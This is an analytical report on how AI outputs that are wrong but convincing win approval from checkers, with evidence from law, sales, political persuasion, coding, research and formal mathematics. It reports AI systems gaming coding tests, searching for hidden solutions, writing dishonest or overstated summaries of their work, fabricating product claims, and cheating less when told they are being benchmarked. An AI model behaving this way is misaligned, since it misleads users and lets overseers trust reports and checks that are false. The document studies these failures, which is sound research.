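In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three AI systems 60 cases on Indian contract law, including a reform that had changed when courts must order a party to carry out a contract. ChatGPT gave wrong but highly confident answers in 4 cases (6.7%), Perplexity in 9 (15.0%) and Meta AI in 19 (31.7%). Meta AI often applied the law as it stood before the reform, while rating its own confidence at 9.1 out of 10 on average. These rates don't measure how often a reader would have accepted the wrong answers.

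Many people who use AI for legal problems may never check whether the answers are right. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 153 Reddit accounts of using AI for real legal problems. A minority of the users compared several models' answers or asked other Reddit users to review the advice, but most accounts did not mention any verification. Some of these people may have checked without saying so, and people who post on Reddit are not typical clients. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people without lawyers ask questions in the ways most likely to produce errors and are also the least able to detect them. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

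### Invented citations in court

Court filings are the best-documented case of wrong AI output winning approval in real work. Schneiders and colleagues recount that the injured passenger's lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* relied on cases an AI had made up. About two weeks after the filing, the airline's lawyers told the court they could not find most of those cases. In another case, a lawyer cited false cases from Google's Bard, and the court itself had to search for them.

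In both cases, the lawyer who filed the false citations didn't catch them, but the next checker did. When a brief cites a real case but misstates what it decided, the error is harder to catch because someone has to read the case.

Damien Charlotin's database of more than 2,000 cases can't be used to calculate a false approval rate because it leaves out invented citations that nobody caught and AI-assisted briefs whose citations were sound. A random sample of filings, with every citation checked, would provide both missing figures. Until then, the record can't show that wrong briefs do better than correct ones on any of the three measures.

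### Competing for buyers and voters

Buyers and voters choose between competing messages, so experiments with such messages come closest to testing approval as a market would. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, and each model learned from the messages that most of them preferred. GPT-4o then compared the messages with the original product description, candidate biography or news article and flagged false claims.

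The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The table gives the rates for both models, and a range where two training methods produced different results.

| Type of false claim | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% to 2.6% |
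| Disinformation in campaign messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% to 7.2% |
| Disinformation in campaign messages | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% to 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% to 6.6% |

False claims became more common in every row but the last, where disinformation fell even though the model won over more of its simulated readers. Competition for approval therefore tended to reduce accuracy.

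El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches from Llama before and after training, and people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). False claims can't explain much of that preference unless GPT-4o missed most of them, because it found misrepresentations in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if every one of those pitches had won because of its false claim, and would otherwise have had an even chance, the win rate would have risen by only about 1.3 points, not 6.2. The experiment shows that false claims increased alongside approval, but not that wrong pitches beat accurate ones.

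A much larger study found a similar pattern in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Extra training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically reduced accuracy.

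This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the participants were real people and the researchers checked the facts, but it doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The methods worked by having models quickly find and use a lot of information. A model that makes more claims may be more persuasive because of the true ones and get more things wrong as a side effect.

Return on effort, the third kind of crossover, depends on the penalty for a rejected or exposed answer. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested this with AI merchants that competed for sales and could invent product features. Even when told to be honest, merchants under pressure to win had fabrication rates between 43% and 93%. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals barely helped. Only a warning about a penalty to the merchant's reputation substantially reduced fabrication.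 It cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemma and Llama stayed at 81% and 72%. The drop in the first two models fits the earlier calculation, in which a modest penalty for rejection gave honest work the higher return.

Deception does not always benefit the deceiver, though. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that AI bargainers that tried harder to maximize their gain also deceived more. Yet the better-informed side in these experiments did not capture most of the value in a deal, contrary to what standard bargaining theory predicts. None of these studies measured how much effort a false claim saved, so they give no direct estimate of the return on effort.

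### Overstated research

AI can easily game approval in research write-ups, because the same system can run the experiment and describe how well it went. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

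The write-ups did not fool Epoch's researchers, who could compare the claims with measured performance. A manager or funder who read only the write-up could not make that comparison. The experiment produced convincing wrong answers, but nobody has measured how many such readers would approve them. Experts can also reject weak research when no single number is decisive. When agents spent six days on two unpublished research questions, the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

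AI judges may be easier to persuade than these scientists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Yet the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a crossover, with an AI as the checker and Epoch's grading as the ground truth. A similar model trained on such a judge's scores could exploit that preference.

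### Fields with and without evidence

The clearest evidence comes from tasks with an answer key, a set of tests or an expert grader, not from the fields at the bottom of the ranking. Only two of the eight example tasks, code changes and court briefs, have close counterparts in these studies. So the lack of recorded crossovers in strategy memos is not evidence that such memos are safe.

In the table, "crossover" means that wrong answers beat right ones in at least one part of a study. Programming is in the second group because the estimate that most approved programs were wrong combines figures from different sets of problems.

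| Evidence | Field | Who judged | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured crossover | Reading questions | 35 readers, three minutes each | *J* fell to −0.17 in one of two experiments, both with a faulty training setup | Wen and colleagues |
| Measured crossover | Dermatology questions | 46 physicians | Wrong answers won 15 of 23 contests when a source seemed to support them, but only 17 of 48 overall | Chanda and colleagues |
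| Measured crossover | Epoch AI's own work | AI models | Models preferred their own output to better human work | Hong |
| False approval only | Programming problems | 10 students, ten minutes each | False approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9% | Wen and colleagues |
| False approval only | Patients' medical questions | 96 laypeople | 87% of low-accuracy answers accepted, against 95% of high-accuracy ones | Shekar and colleagues |
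| False approval only | Court briefs | The people who filed them | More than 2,000 known cases, but no rate | Charlotin |
| No false approval rate | Legal advice to laypeople | 288 laypeople | Preferred AI advice of unmeasured accuracy | Schneiders and colleagues |
| No false approval rate | Sales pitches | Buyers in 925 comparisons | Preferred the trained model's pitches, few of which had false claims | El and Zou |
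| No false approval rate | Political persuasion | 76,977 people | More persuasive models were less accurate | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| No false approval rate | AI research | Epoch AI's researchers | Write-ups overstated the results | Owen and Bye |
| Not tested in these studies | Machine-checked proofs, tax returns, screening mammograms, company valuations, strategy memos, policy forecasts | – | – | – |

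## What besides checkability decides where approval gaming appears first?

The ranking measures how easily a wrong answer could win approval in each field. But a model learns to exploit a checker's mistakes only when developers train it on that checker's verdicts or customers choose models by them. Developers train models most heavily on tasks that are easy to score, so approval gaming might appear first in programming, even though the ranking puts code changes second safest of the eight tasks.

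### Test-gaming in programming

To train a coding model, developers typically give it a copy of a software project and a description of a problem, then score its solution with hidden tests. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that this needs no human judgment, so it is easy to do on a large scale. Whenever a model passes the tests without solving the problem, the training reinforces the method it used.

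*Countdown-Code* (2026) measured this effect in small open models. In one of them, the rate of test-gaming on a standard set of programming problems rose from 3% to 38% after training on example solutions and then with reinforcement learning. The training used different problems, so the gaming carried over to new ones. But the researchers built their training tasks to study gaming, so 38% is not an estimate for commercial models.

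Gui tested commercial models on 20 hard problems from three large open-source projects, including Linux. He removed the official solutions from the models' copies of the projects and blocked internet access, so searching for the answers was pointless. Nearly every model still searched on at least some problems, looking through the project's history, its internal storage and the rest of the computer. Gui believes the models learned this in training environments that did contain the answers. This is plausible, but the study did not train any models to confirm it.

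Copying an official solution is not quite approval gaming, because the copied code would be correct, but other tests come closer. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for coding problems that had no legitimate solution, so any apparent success was false. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures on how often models described their coding work dishonestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) covers tasks in which models use software tools. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, gives tentative results for tasks that offer an easy way to cheat.

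| What the test counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits in tasks with software tools | 0% to 13.9%, depending on the model | *Reward Hacking Benchmark* |
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | 45.0% for Opus 4.6, 37.5% for Mythos Preview | *Reward Hacking* |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 | Digital Applied |
| Cheating on tasks that make it easy | About 30% for Opus 5.5, about 10% for Fable 5.2 | peralice |

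The tests are too different to compare one row with another, and most were designed to elicit gaming. None measures how often gaming happens in ordinary use. But they support the objection that a field can have fast, easy checks and still see a lot of gaming.

### First appearance and lasting advantage

The reply to this objection is that people find and correct gaming sooner in a field with good checks. In 2025, users reported that Claude models were looking up future solutions in a project's history. Claude Opus 4.8 did not do this in Gui's tests. Its only flagged action was on a problem about building software, where Gui considers that action normal engineering. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports that the model was less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it had finished a task.

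Developers can only correct the cheating they detect, and models may be learning to recognize tests. In one of peralice's tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark measuring its behavior. With the same sentence added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. Some of the apparent improvement in newer models may therefore disappear when nothing indicates that they are being tested.

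Programmers can compare a model's account of its work with the commands it ran and the code it wrote. A board has no such record for checking whether a strategy memo's reasoning was sound. If models began gaming both tasks on the same day, researchers might document the problem in code within weeks and in memos only after years. Where gaming is first recorded therefore depends as much on where people can see it as on where it began. The ranking better predicts where wrong answers will keep winning approval than where they will first win it.

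### How much people use AI

The number of wrong answers that win approval also depends on how many answers people ask for. If AI writes a million code changes a month, 20% of them are wrong, and checkers approve 5% of the wrong ones, then 10,000 mistakes win approval. If AI writes 1,000 strategy memos in the same month, 40% of them are bad, and directors approve 80% of the bad ones, only 320 bad memos win approval. Although the directors approve bad work at 16 times the checkers' rate, the first scandal will probably involve code.

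Lee and colleagues estimated where people use AI agents by comparing about 888,000 sets of agent instructions shared on GitHub with the tasks in O*NET. Better-paid occupations matched more closely among those that require a bachelor's degree or less, but less closely among those that require a master's degree or more. Well-paid experts may therefore be handing over less of their work than AI could do, which would delay the first cases of approval gaming in their fields. But people who share agent instructions on GitHub are unusually technical, and the data leave out ordinary chatbot conversations, which an executive might well use to draft a memo.

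### How good the model is at the real task

A model that can do the work has less to gain from faking it. Suppose a checker approves 90% of correct answers, 10% of wrong answers from honest attempts and 50% of answers written mainly to convince. If honest attempts succeed with probability *q*, then

approval from honest attempts = 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*.

Honest attempts win approval more than 50% of the time only when *q*, the share of problems the model can solve, is above 0.5. A model that can solve 80% of the problems wins approval 74% of the time, so training is likely to favor honest work. If it can solve only 20%, its approval rate falls to 26%, and training is likely to favor faking.

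Gui's results fit this pattern. Models usually tried the task honestly first and searched for the answer when they got stuck. None searched when asked to correct a malformed email address in a file header, but seven of the eight models in the main comparison did when asked to fix a subtle fault in how a compiler produces debugging information. Chandna and colleagues' corrected reading experiment also fits, since the model learned to answer correctly once it could see the whole passage.

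Greater ability does not always help, because a better model may also write more convincing fakes. If the checker approved 70% of fakes instead of 50%, honest work would be approved more often than fakes only when *q* was above 0.75. People also give better models harder problems, which can keep *q* low even as the models improve.

### Opponents and liability

In some fields, another party profits from finding mistakes. Suppose it costs $800 to look up every citation in an opponent's brief, and exposing an invented one is worth $50,000 to the client. The search is worth the money if more than 1.6% of briefs contain an invented citation. The airline's lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* had this kind of incentive to check the other side's cases. When a company's directors read a strategy memo, no opponent has a similar incentive to check it for them.

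The same kind of work can have an opponent in one setting and not in another. Someone trying to buy a company has good reason to attack the seller's valuation, but a board that commissioned a valuation to justify a deal it already wants has little reason to look for faults in it.

Liability makes the producer pay for mistakes. The threat of a penalty curbed fabrication by some AI merchants, but a penalty requires someone to prove the mistake. A client can show that a tax preparer misapplied a rule, but a company would struggle to prove that a bad memo, rather than a competitor, caused its losses. Liability therefore deters approval gaming most in fields where outcomes are already fairly clear, so it tends to widen the differences between fields in the ranking.

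AI can also play the opponent. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes judging systems in which one AI raises objections to another's answer, including a system that stages arguments for a plaintiff and a defendant. This costs far less than hiring opposing counsel, but the AI critic has nothing at stake, and AI judges often make the same mistakes as each other.

### Cheaper checking by machine

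An ordinary AI judge sees only the answer and any material supplied with it. The newer judges that You et al. survey can gather evidence themselves, for example by running code or comparing a recommended drug dose with current prescribing information. This could make citations, tax rules and medical claims much easier to check. But the gains were uneven when You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks. These judges also wouldn't help much with strategy memos, because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

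Machine checking has changed mathematics more than any other field. Mathematicians traditionally rely on experts to read a new proof, which can take months or years. On the ranking's four-point scales, a new proof in ordinary mathematical language might score 3 for delay, 1 for noise, 3 for expertise and 3 for cost. Multiplying these rough estimates gives 27, which would put the proof between the code change (16) and the court brief (36). The same proof written in Lean scores 1 on every scale and ranks first.

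In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that this proof came with a Lean certificate, although hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, could not read the paper without AI help. If approval had depended on experts reading the proof, it would have been delayed.

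Making proofs checkable has also become much easier. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, describes translating a 145-page research paper into Lean in about 36 hours, and says such work went from possible to easy in six months. Length is no longer a barrier either. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, and the proof is too long for anyone to review by hand. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

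Much of mathematics has not yet adopted machine-checked proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate. OpenAI had to withdraw three proofs within days and repair 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by a Lean specialist, reports that three papers OpenAI retracted because of a sign error had no Lean code.

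Very large proofs can also be hard for an outsider to check. A blogger who tried to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran out of memory and had to borrow a 96-core machine from Anthropic. Lean, the proof checker, has also had a bug that affected its soundness.

### What a human still has to confirm

Lean checks the proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. The Xena Project gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so setting *a*, *b* and *c* to zero makes it false.

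A mistake that makes a statement false will come to light because nobody can prove the statement. The more dangerous mistake makes a statement easier to prove, for example by adding an assumption or weakening the conclusion. Lean will then accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The Xena Project found that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have been misled.

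The amount there is to read varies enormously. One OpenAI result concerns where a function central to the study of prime numbers can equal zero. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. For the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, the Xena Project counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the most important ones.

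AI can do some of this reading. In *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 197 formal statements from real projects and asked whether each matched its source. The best model wrongly approved 19% of the 110 mismatches and wrongly rejected about 14% of the sound statements. With instructions that required a more structured comparison, it wrongly approved only 7% but wrongly rejected about 46%, so the index *J* fell from 0.67 to 0.47. An AI proposed the reference labels and a person decided the uncertain cases, so some labels may be wrong.

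If developers trained a model on approval from both Lean and an AI reviewer, gaming would most likely appear in the formal statement. A model could get credit for a famous theorem by proving an easier one that the reviewer mistook for it. Mathematicians can reduce this risk by writing the formal statement themselves before the AI starts work, which takes little effort for a nine-line statement but a lot for one that needs thousands of lines of definitions.

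DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue more broadly in *The Industrialization of Noise* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it, and that large numbers of unreadable proofs will exhaust the attention this requires. They are right that Lean cannot supply understanding, but a proof that nobody understands can still be correct. Their objection is therefore stronger against using Lean to replace mathematical culture than against using it to guard against false proofs. The shortage of attention does matter for approval gaming if nobody is left to read the formal statements.

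### Combining pressure and opportunity

A ranking that predicts first appearance should include both factors. The simplest version is

gaming score = training pressure × false approval rate.

Training pressure is the amount of reinforcement learning done on a field's tasks, relative to other fields. Developers don't publish this by field, so it would have to be approximated with an index of where such training is feasible. The false approval rate should count only exploitable errors.

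The table uses invented numbers to show how the two factors can change the order.

| | Training pressure | False approval rate | Gaming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes now | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Strategy memos now | 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Code changes after better tests | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Strategy memos after more training | 5 | 80% | 4.0 |

Strategy memos are 16 times as exposed to approval gaming as code if we count only the false approval rate. Code comes first when we include training pressure, because developers train on it 50 times as much. If better tests then cut the false approval rate for code to 1%, memos rank first again, although nothing about them has changed. If developers also start training on memos, perhaps using an AI judge's scores, the memos' exposure rises from less than twice that of code to eight times.

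Multiplying the factors understates the risk in a field with no training of its own, because it gives that field a score of zero. A model may still game approval there after learning to do so in other fields, as the small models in *Countdown-Code* carried gaming from one set of programming problems to another. Customers also encourage gaming when they keep the assistant whose memos they like best.

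## Could the ranking forecast the first cases, and how would that be tested?

It is easy to draw up a ranking that fits the cases already on record. To test whether it can forecast new ones, researchers would have to publish the ranking first and then measure every field in the same way. Existing studies can't replace that test because they used different kinds of checkers, time limits and answer keys.

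### A test in six steps

1. Publish the ranking before collecting any data, and name the checker for each task. Publish a simpler rival as well, such as a ranking by how routine the work is.
2. Choose the crossover measure. The index *J*, the approval rate for correct outputs minus the rate for wrong ones, is a good choice. The wrong share of approved work also depends on how often the AI succeeds, so a field could look bad merely because its problems are hard.
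3. Collect correct and wrong outputs in each field from the same AI models. Some of the wrong ones should come from models trained to win approval, since honest mistakes may be easier to spot.
4. Have ordinary checkers approve or reject each output in the time they would normally spend on it.
5. Audit a random sample of both the approved and the rejected outputs, using auditors who don't know the checkers' verdicts.
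6. Calculate *J* for each field, order the fields from highest to lowest, and compare that order with the published one.

Realistic checking is hard to arrange in a test. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study had too little time to read the whole passage, and more time might have removed the crossover. Checkers also look harder when they expect mistakes. Lijo's AI checker, for example, missed most of the wrong figures when told that errors were rare. If checkers know that half the outputs in a test are wrong, *J* will probably be too high. Researchers could avoid this by mixing test outputs into checkers' normal work, with their consent.

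The test would also be expensive. Suppose each field has 200 correct and 200 wrong outputs, and checkers approve 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. *J* is then 0.60, with a margin of error of about 0.08, and two such fields would have to differ by about 0.11 for the difference to be significant. Covering GDPval's 44 occupations would take 17,600 reviews. At GDPval's average of $86 per review, they would cost about $1.5 million, before any audits.

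### Why eight tasks are too few

Spearman's rank correlation, *ρ*, measures how closely two orders agree. If *d* is the difference between a task's predicted and observed ranks, then for *n* tasks without ties

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

The rank correlation *ρ* is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and close to 0 on average when they are unrelated. With eight tasks, *ρ* must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the squared differences in rank can add up to no more than 22. With 44 occupations, about 0.30 is enough.

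If the true correlation is 0.5, the ranking is useful but far from perfect. A test with eight tasks would then have only about a 20% chance of reaching the threshold, while a test with 44 occupations would have about a 93% chance. Even if the eight tasks gave a correlation of 0.74, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.04 to 0.95.

A significant result with these eight tasks would also prove little, because most people could guess the rough order. Proofs and code are easiest to check, briefs, mammograms and tax returns are harder, and valuations, memos and forecasts are hardest. If the observed order follows those three groups, even a ranking that reverses the order within every group has a correlation of 0.79 with it. Eight tasks can therefore show how a ranking works, but they can hardly show that measuring delay, noise, expertise and cost improves on a guess.

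The rival ranking helps to answer that question. Suppose that, across 44 occupations, the published ranking has a correlation of 0.50 with the observed order. A simple measure of routine work has a correlation of 0.60 with the observed order and 0.80 with the published ranking. The published ranking easily passes the 0.30 threshold, but its partial correlation, which removes what the simple measure already explains, is

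(0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60) / √[(1 − 0.80²)(1 − 0.60²)] = 0.04.

In that case, the four measures would have added almost nothing.

Even a sample of 44 occupations may provide less information than its size suggests, because related occupations share tasks and checkers. If it provided only as much as 20 unrelated occupations, the threshold would rise to about 0.45.

### When a missing audit looks like a good result

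Fields where audits are slowest or impossible should do worst. Suppose auditors examine 100 approved code changes and 100 approved strategy memos. They reach a verdict on 98 of the code changes and find 10 wrong, but reach a verdict on only 20 of the memos and find 5 wrong. The true number of bad code changes must be between 10 and 12, while the number of bad memos could be anywhere from 5 to 85. Counting only confirmed mistakes would make memos look twice as safe as code, even though the audit can't show which has fewer mistakes.

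If the other 80 memos resemble the 20, about 25 of the 100 are bad. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies a similar problem in judging algorithms. It reaches a single answer only by assuming that, among otherwise similar cases, the outcomes people see are a random sample, and that every kind of case has some chance of being seen. Strategy memos may break both assumptions, since companies are more likely to investigate failures and some kinds of advice never have a clear outcome.

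Sometimes the checker's decision hides the outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. When a defendant stays in jail until trial, nobody learns whether they would have come to court if released. Likewise, a board that rejects a memo never sees what the advice would have achieved, so it can't find out how often it turns down good work.

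Medical researchers have measured how misleading such gaps can be. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes a hypothetical scan that flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find disease in 50. They biopsy only 40 of the other 400 and find disease in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cases, or 9%. If disease is as common among the unbiopsied patients in each group as among the biopsied ones, the scan missed about 50 of 117 cases, or 43%. But if the doctors had found 1 case instead of 5 among the 40, this corrected figure would have been 13%. A false approval rate that relies on a few audits of approved work would be just as unstable.

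Auditing some memos less thoroughly than others can create a different bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that a test looks more accurate than it is when positive results get a better follow-up test than negative ones. Researchers would make the same mistake if they investigated rejected memos thoroughly but relied on a second opinion for approved ones.

Leaving out valuations, memos and forecasts, which have no audits, doesn't solve the problem either. Only five tasks would remain, and the ranking would have to put all five in the right order for the result to be significant at the 5% level.

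### Planted errors, old questions and waiting

Planting errors in sound work is a partial remedy, because researchers then know what the checker should find. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors into each of three medical papers. More than 400 of the *BMJ*'s peer reviewers read each paper, and on average they found three or fewer of the nine.

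The result depends heavily on which errors researchers plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was so basic that AI models did too well for the test to be useful, and making good errors required deleting text as well as altering it. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest AI systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors, while the weakest caught under 5% of even the blatant ones. Comparing fields would therefore require equally subtle errors in each, and there is no obvious way to tell whether a misread legal precedent is as subtle an error as a misjudged market.

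Planted errors can also look out of place. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, had an AI insert contradictions into machine-learning papers. Human readers checked 50 of these contradictions and judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding text. The researchers also tested their reviewing system on papers withdrawn by their authors because of real errors. In only 26% of these papers did the system raise a problem similar to the error that led to the withdrawal. Teo and colleagues suggest that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, although most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics, outside the system's specialty.

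Testing checkers with planted errors probably makes the worst fields look too safe. Researchers can plant a wrong sales figure in a strategy memo, but not a misjudgment that nobody can recognize yet. Planted errors were also not shaped by training that rewards whatever gets past the checker.

A second remedy is to ask a model questions that were settled after its training data ended. This works only if nothing reveals the answers to the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. If that question appears in a set of settled questions, the answer must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another revealed their answers in this way. Search results can also reveal answers, even when the search engine excludes later pages. One search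 returned an article on the Electoral College that was relevant only because of the events of January 6, 2021.

Human checkers may also remember what happened and catch wrong forecasts that they would have approved at the time, which would make *J* too high. Testing a five-year forecast requires a model whose training data ended at least five years ago, and such a model would be far less persuasive than a current one. All of these biases make forecasting look safer, except for leaks to the model, which mainly make the AI seem more accurate.

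Waiting for outcomes avoids artificial errors and leaks, but at first it undercounts failures in slow fields. Suppose AI begins to win approval for bad work in code and in five-year policy forecasts on the same day. Bugs will appear within months, while the forecasts will still have no recorded errors. Survival analysis can allow for pending cases, but not for outcomes that never become clear. By the time the results arrive, developers will have replaced the model, and some fields may have improved their checks because of the published ranking, which would make the ranking look wrong.

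Combining the remedies would help. Researchers could plant errors in every field and measure real errors in the fields they can audit. If checkers approved 30% of planted errors and 45% of real ones in those fields, the planted-error rate for memos would probably also understate how often checkers approve real errors. Researchers would still have to guess the size of the correction, because memos may differ from every field they can audit.

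### How earlier rankings of occupations fared

Economists have been ranking occupations by exposure to technology for long enough that some of the results can now be checked. The best-known example is Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), which covered 702 occupations and estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk.

*Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) compared that study's risk scores with changes in employment from 2013 to 2018. Occupations with higher risk scores grew more slowly, but the scores explained only 2.4% of the variation. They had no significant effect after controlling for whether jobs were routine or manual. A ranking of approval gaming would need to pass the same kind of comparison with a simple rival.

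Later checks found a similarly weak pattern. ITIF's *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from a technology policy think tank, reports a correlation of −0.26 between risk and job growth through 2021. The number of insurance underwriters, who had the highest risk score, grew by 16.4%, while the number of recreational therapists, who had the lowest, fell by 8.9%.

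Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, followed 70 occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk group and 6% in the moderate-risk group, and rose by 8% in the low-risk group. The high-risk group had both the largest fall, 51% for telemarketers, and the largest rise, 131% for models. Without the models, employment in that group would also have fallen by an average of about 6%. The 70 occupations came from the two ends of a list ranking jobs by how well Microsoft's Copilot suited them, so they are not a representative sample.

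Employment is a harsh test of Frey and Osborne's ranking, because they set out to estimate what computers could do, not how many jobs would disappear. Newer rankings have done much better at predicting who uses AI. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, compared exposure scores with the share of workers in 141 occupations who reported using generative AI between August 2025 and May 2026. The rank correlation with use was 0.71 for Eloundou and colleagues' earlier scores and 0.70 for a 2023 measure by Felten and colleagues. It was only 0.08 for a score that Dominski and colleagues built for the machine learning that came before chatbots, so a ranking made for one technology may be useless for the next.

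*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) also found that the rise in workers' use of AI, from 18% in late 2023 to 25% in early 2024, occurred only in the more exposed jobs. In the 2024 data, use increased steadily with exposure whichever of nine AI models had rated the jobs, but this was true for only six of the models in the 2023 data.

AI's effects on jobs remain harder to predict than its use. Dominski and colleagues found no significant change in total employment in the occupations whose exposure rose most, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of increase in exposure. Their comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern. By contrast, *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found that white-collar occupations in which people mainly produce first drafts, rather than judge them, had grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no change in the trend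 after 2022. A ranking can therefore match the data because it picks up an older trend.

Researchers could also wait for the results and then choose the ranking that fits them best. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that Frey and Osborne's scores were highest in office support and repair work, while Felten's and Eloundou's were highest in more skilled occupations. Because these rankings differ, one of them will probably seem to have predicted the outcome, whatever it is.

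The correlations of about 0.7 with use are encouraging, but a ranking of approval gaming may well do worse, because approval gaming depends on how people check AI's work as well as on whether they use it.

### Which field comes first, and when

A score can rank fields without predicting dates. Frey and Osborne suggested that their probabilities could serve as a "rough timeline". Because most were near 0 or 1, they expected two waves of automation with a plateau between them. Coelli and Borland argue that the gap in the middle more likely came from the statistical model and how experts had labeled the first 70 occupations.

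Forecasters have a poor record on the size and timing of such changes. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites a study that judged about a quarter of US jobs vulnerable to offshoring, but most of those jobs were still growing healthily a decade later. Official US job forecasts got the direction right but added little to extending past trends. Anthropic also found that people used AI for far less than it could do. In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but people's use of Claude covered only 33%. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink say their index identifies where developers can use reinforcement learning, while labor costs and investment determine when they will.

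For approval gaming, a date requires both a starting point and a speed. If *J* falls steadily in a field, then

years to crossover = current *J* / yearly fall in *J*.

Suppose *J* is 0.6 for code and falls by 0.10 a year because developers train heavily on it. Code then reaches the crossover in six years. If *J* is 0.3 for memos and falls by 0.02 a year, memos take 15 years, even though they are worse today. A ranking by current checkability would wrongly put memos first, so any forecast of first cases has to include training pressure.

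Order is still easier to forecast than dates, because some unknowns affect every field alike. If AI progress doubles both speeds, the crossovers come after 3 years and 7.5 years, which changes both dates but not their order. In practice, *J* won't fall in a straight line, and better checks could raise it.

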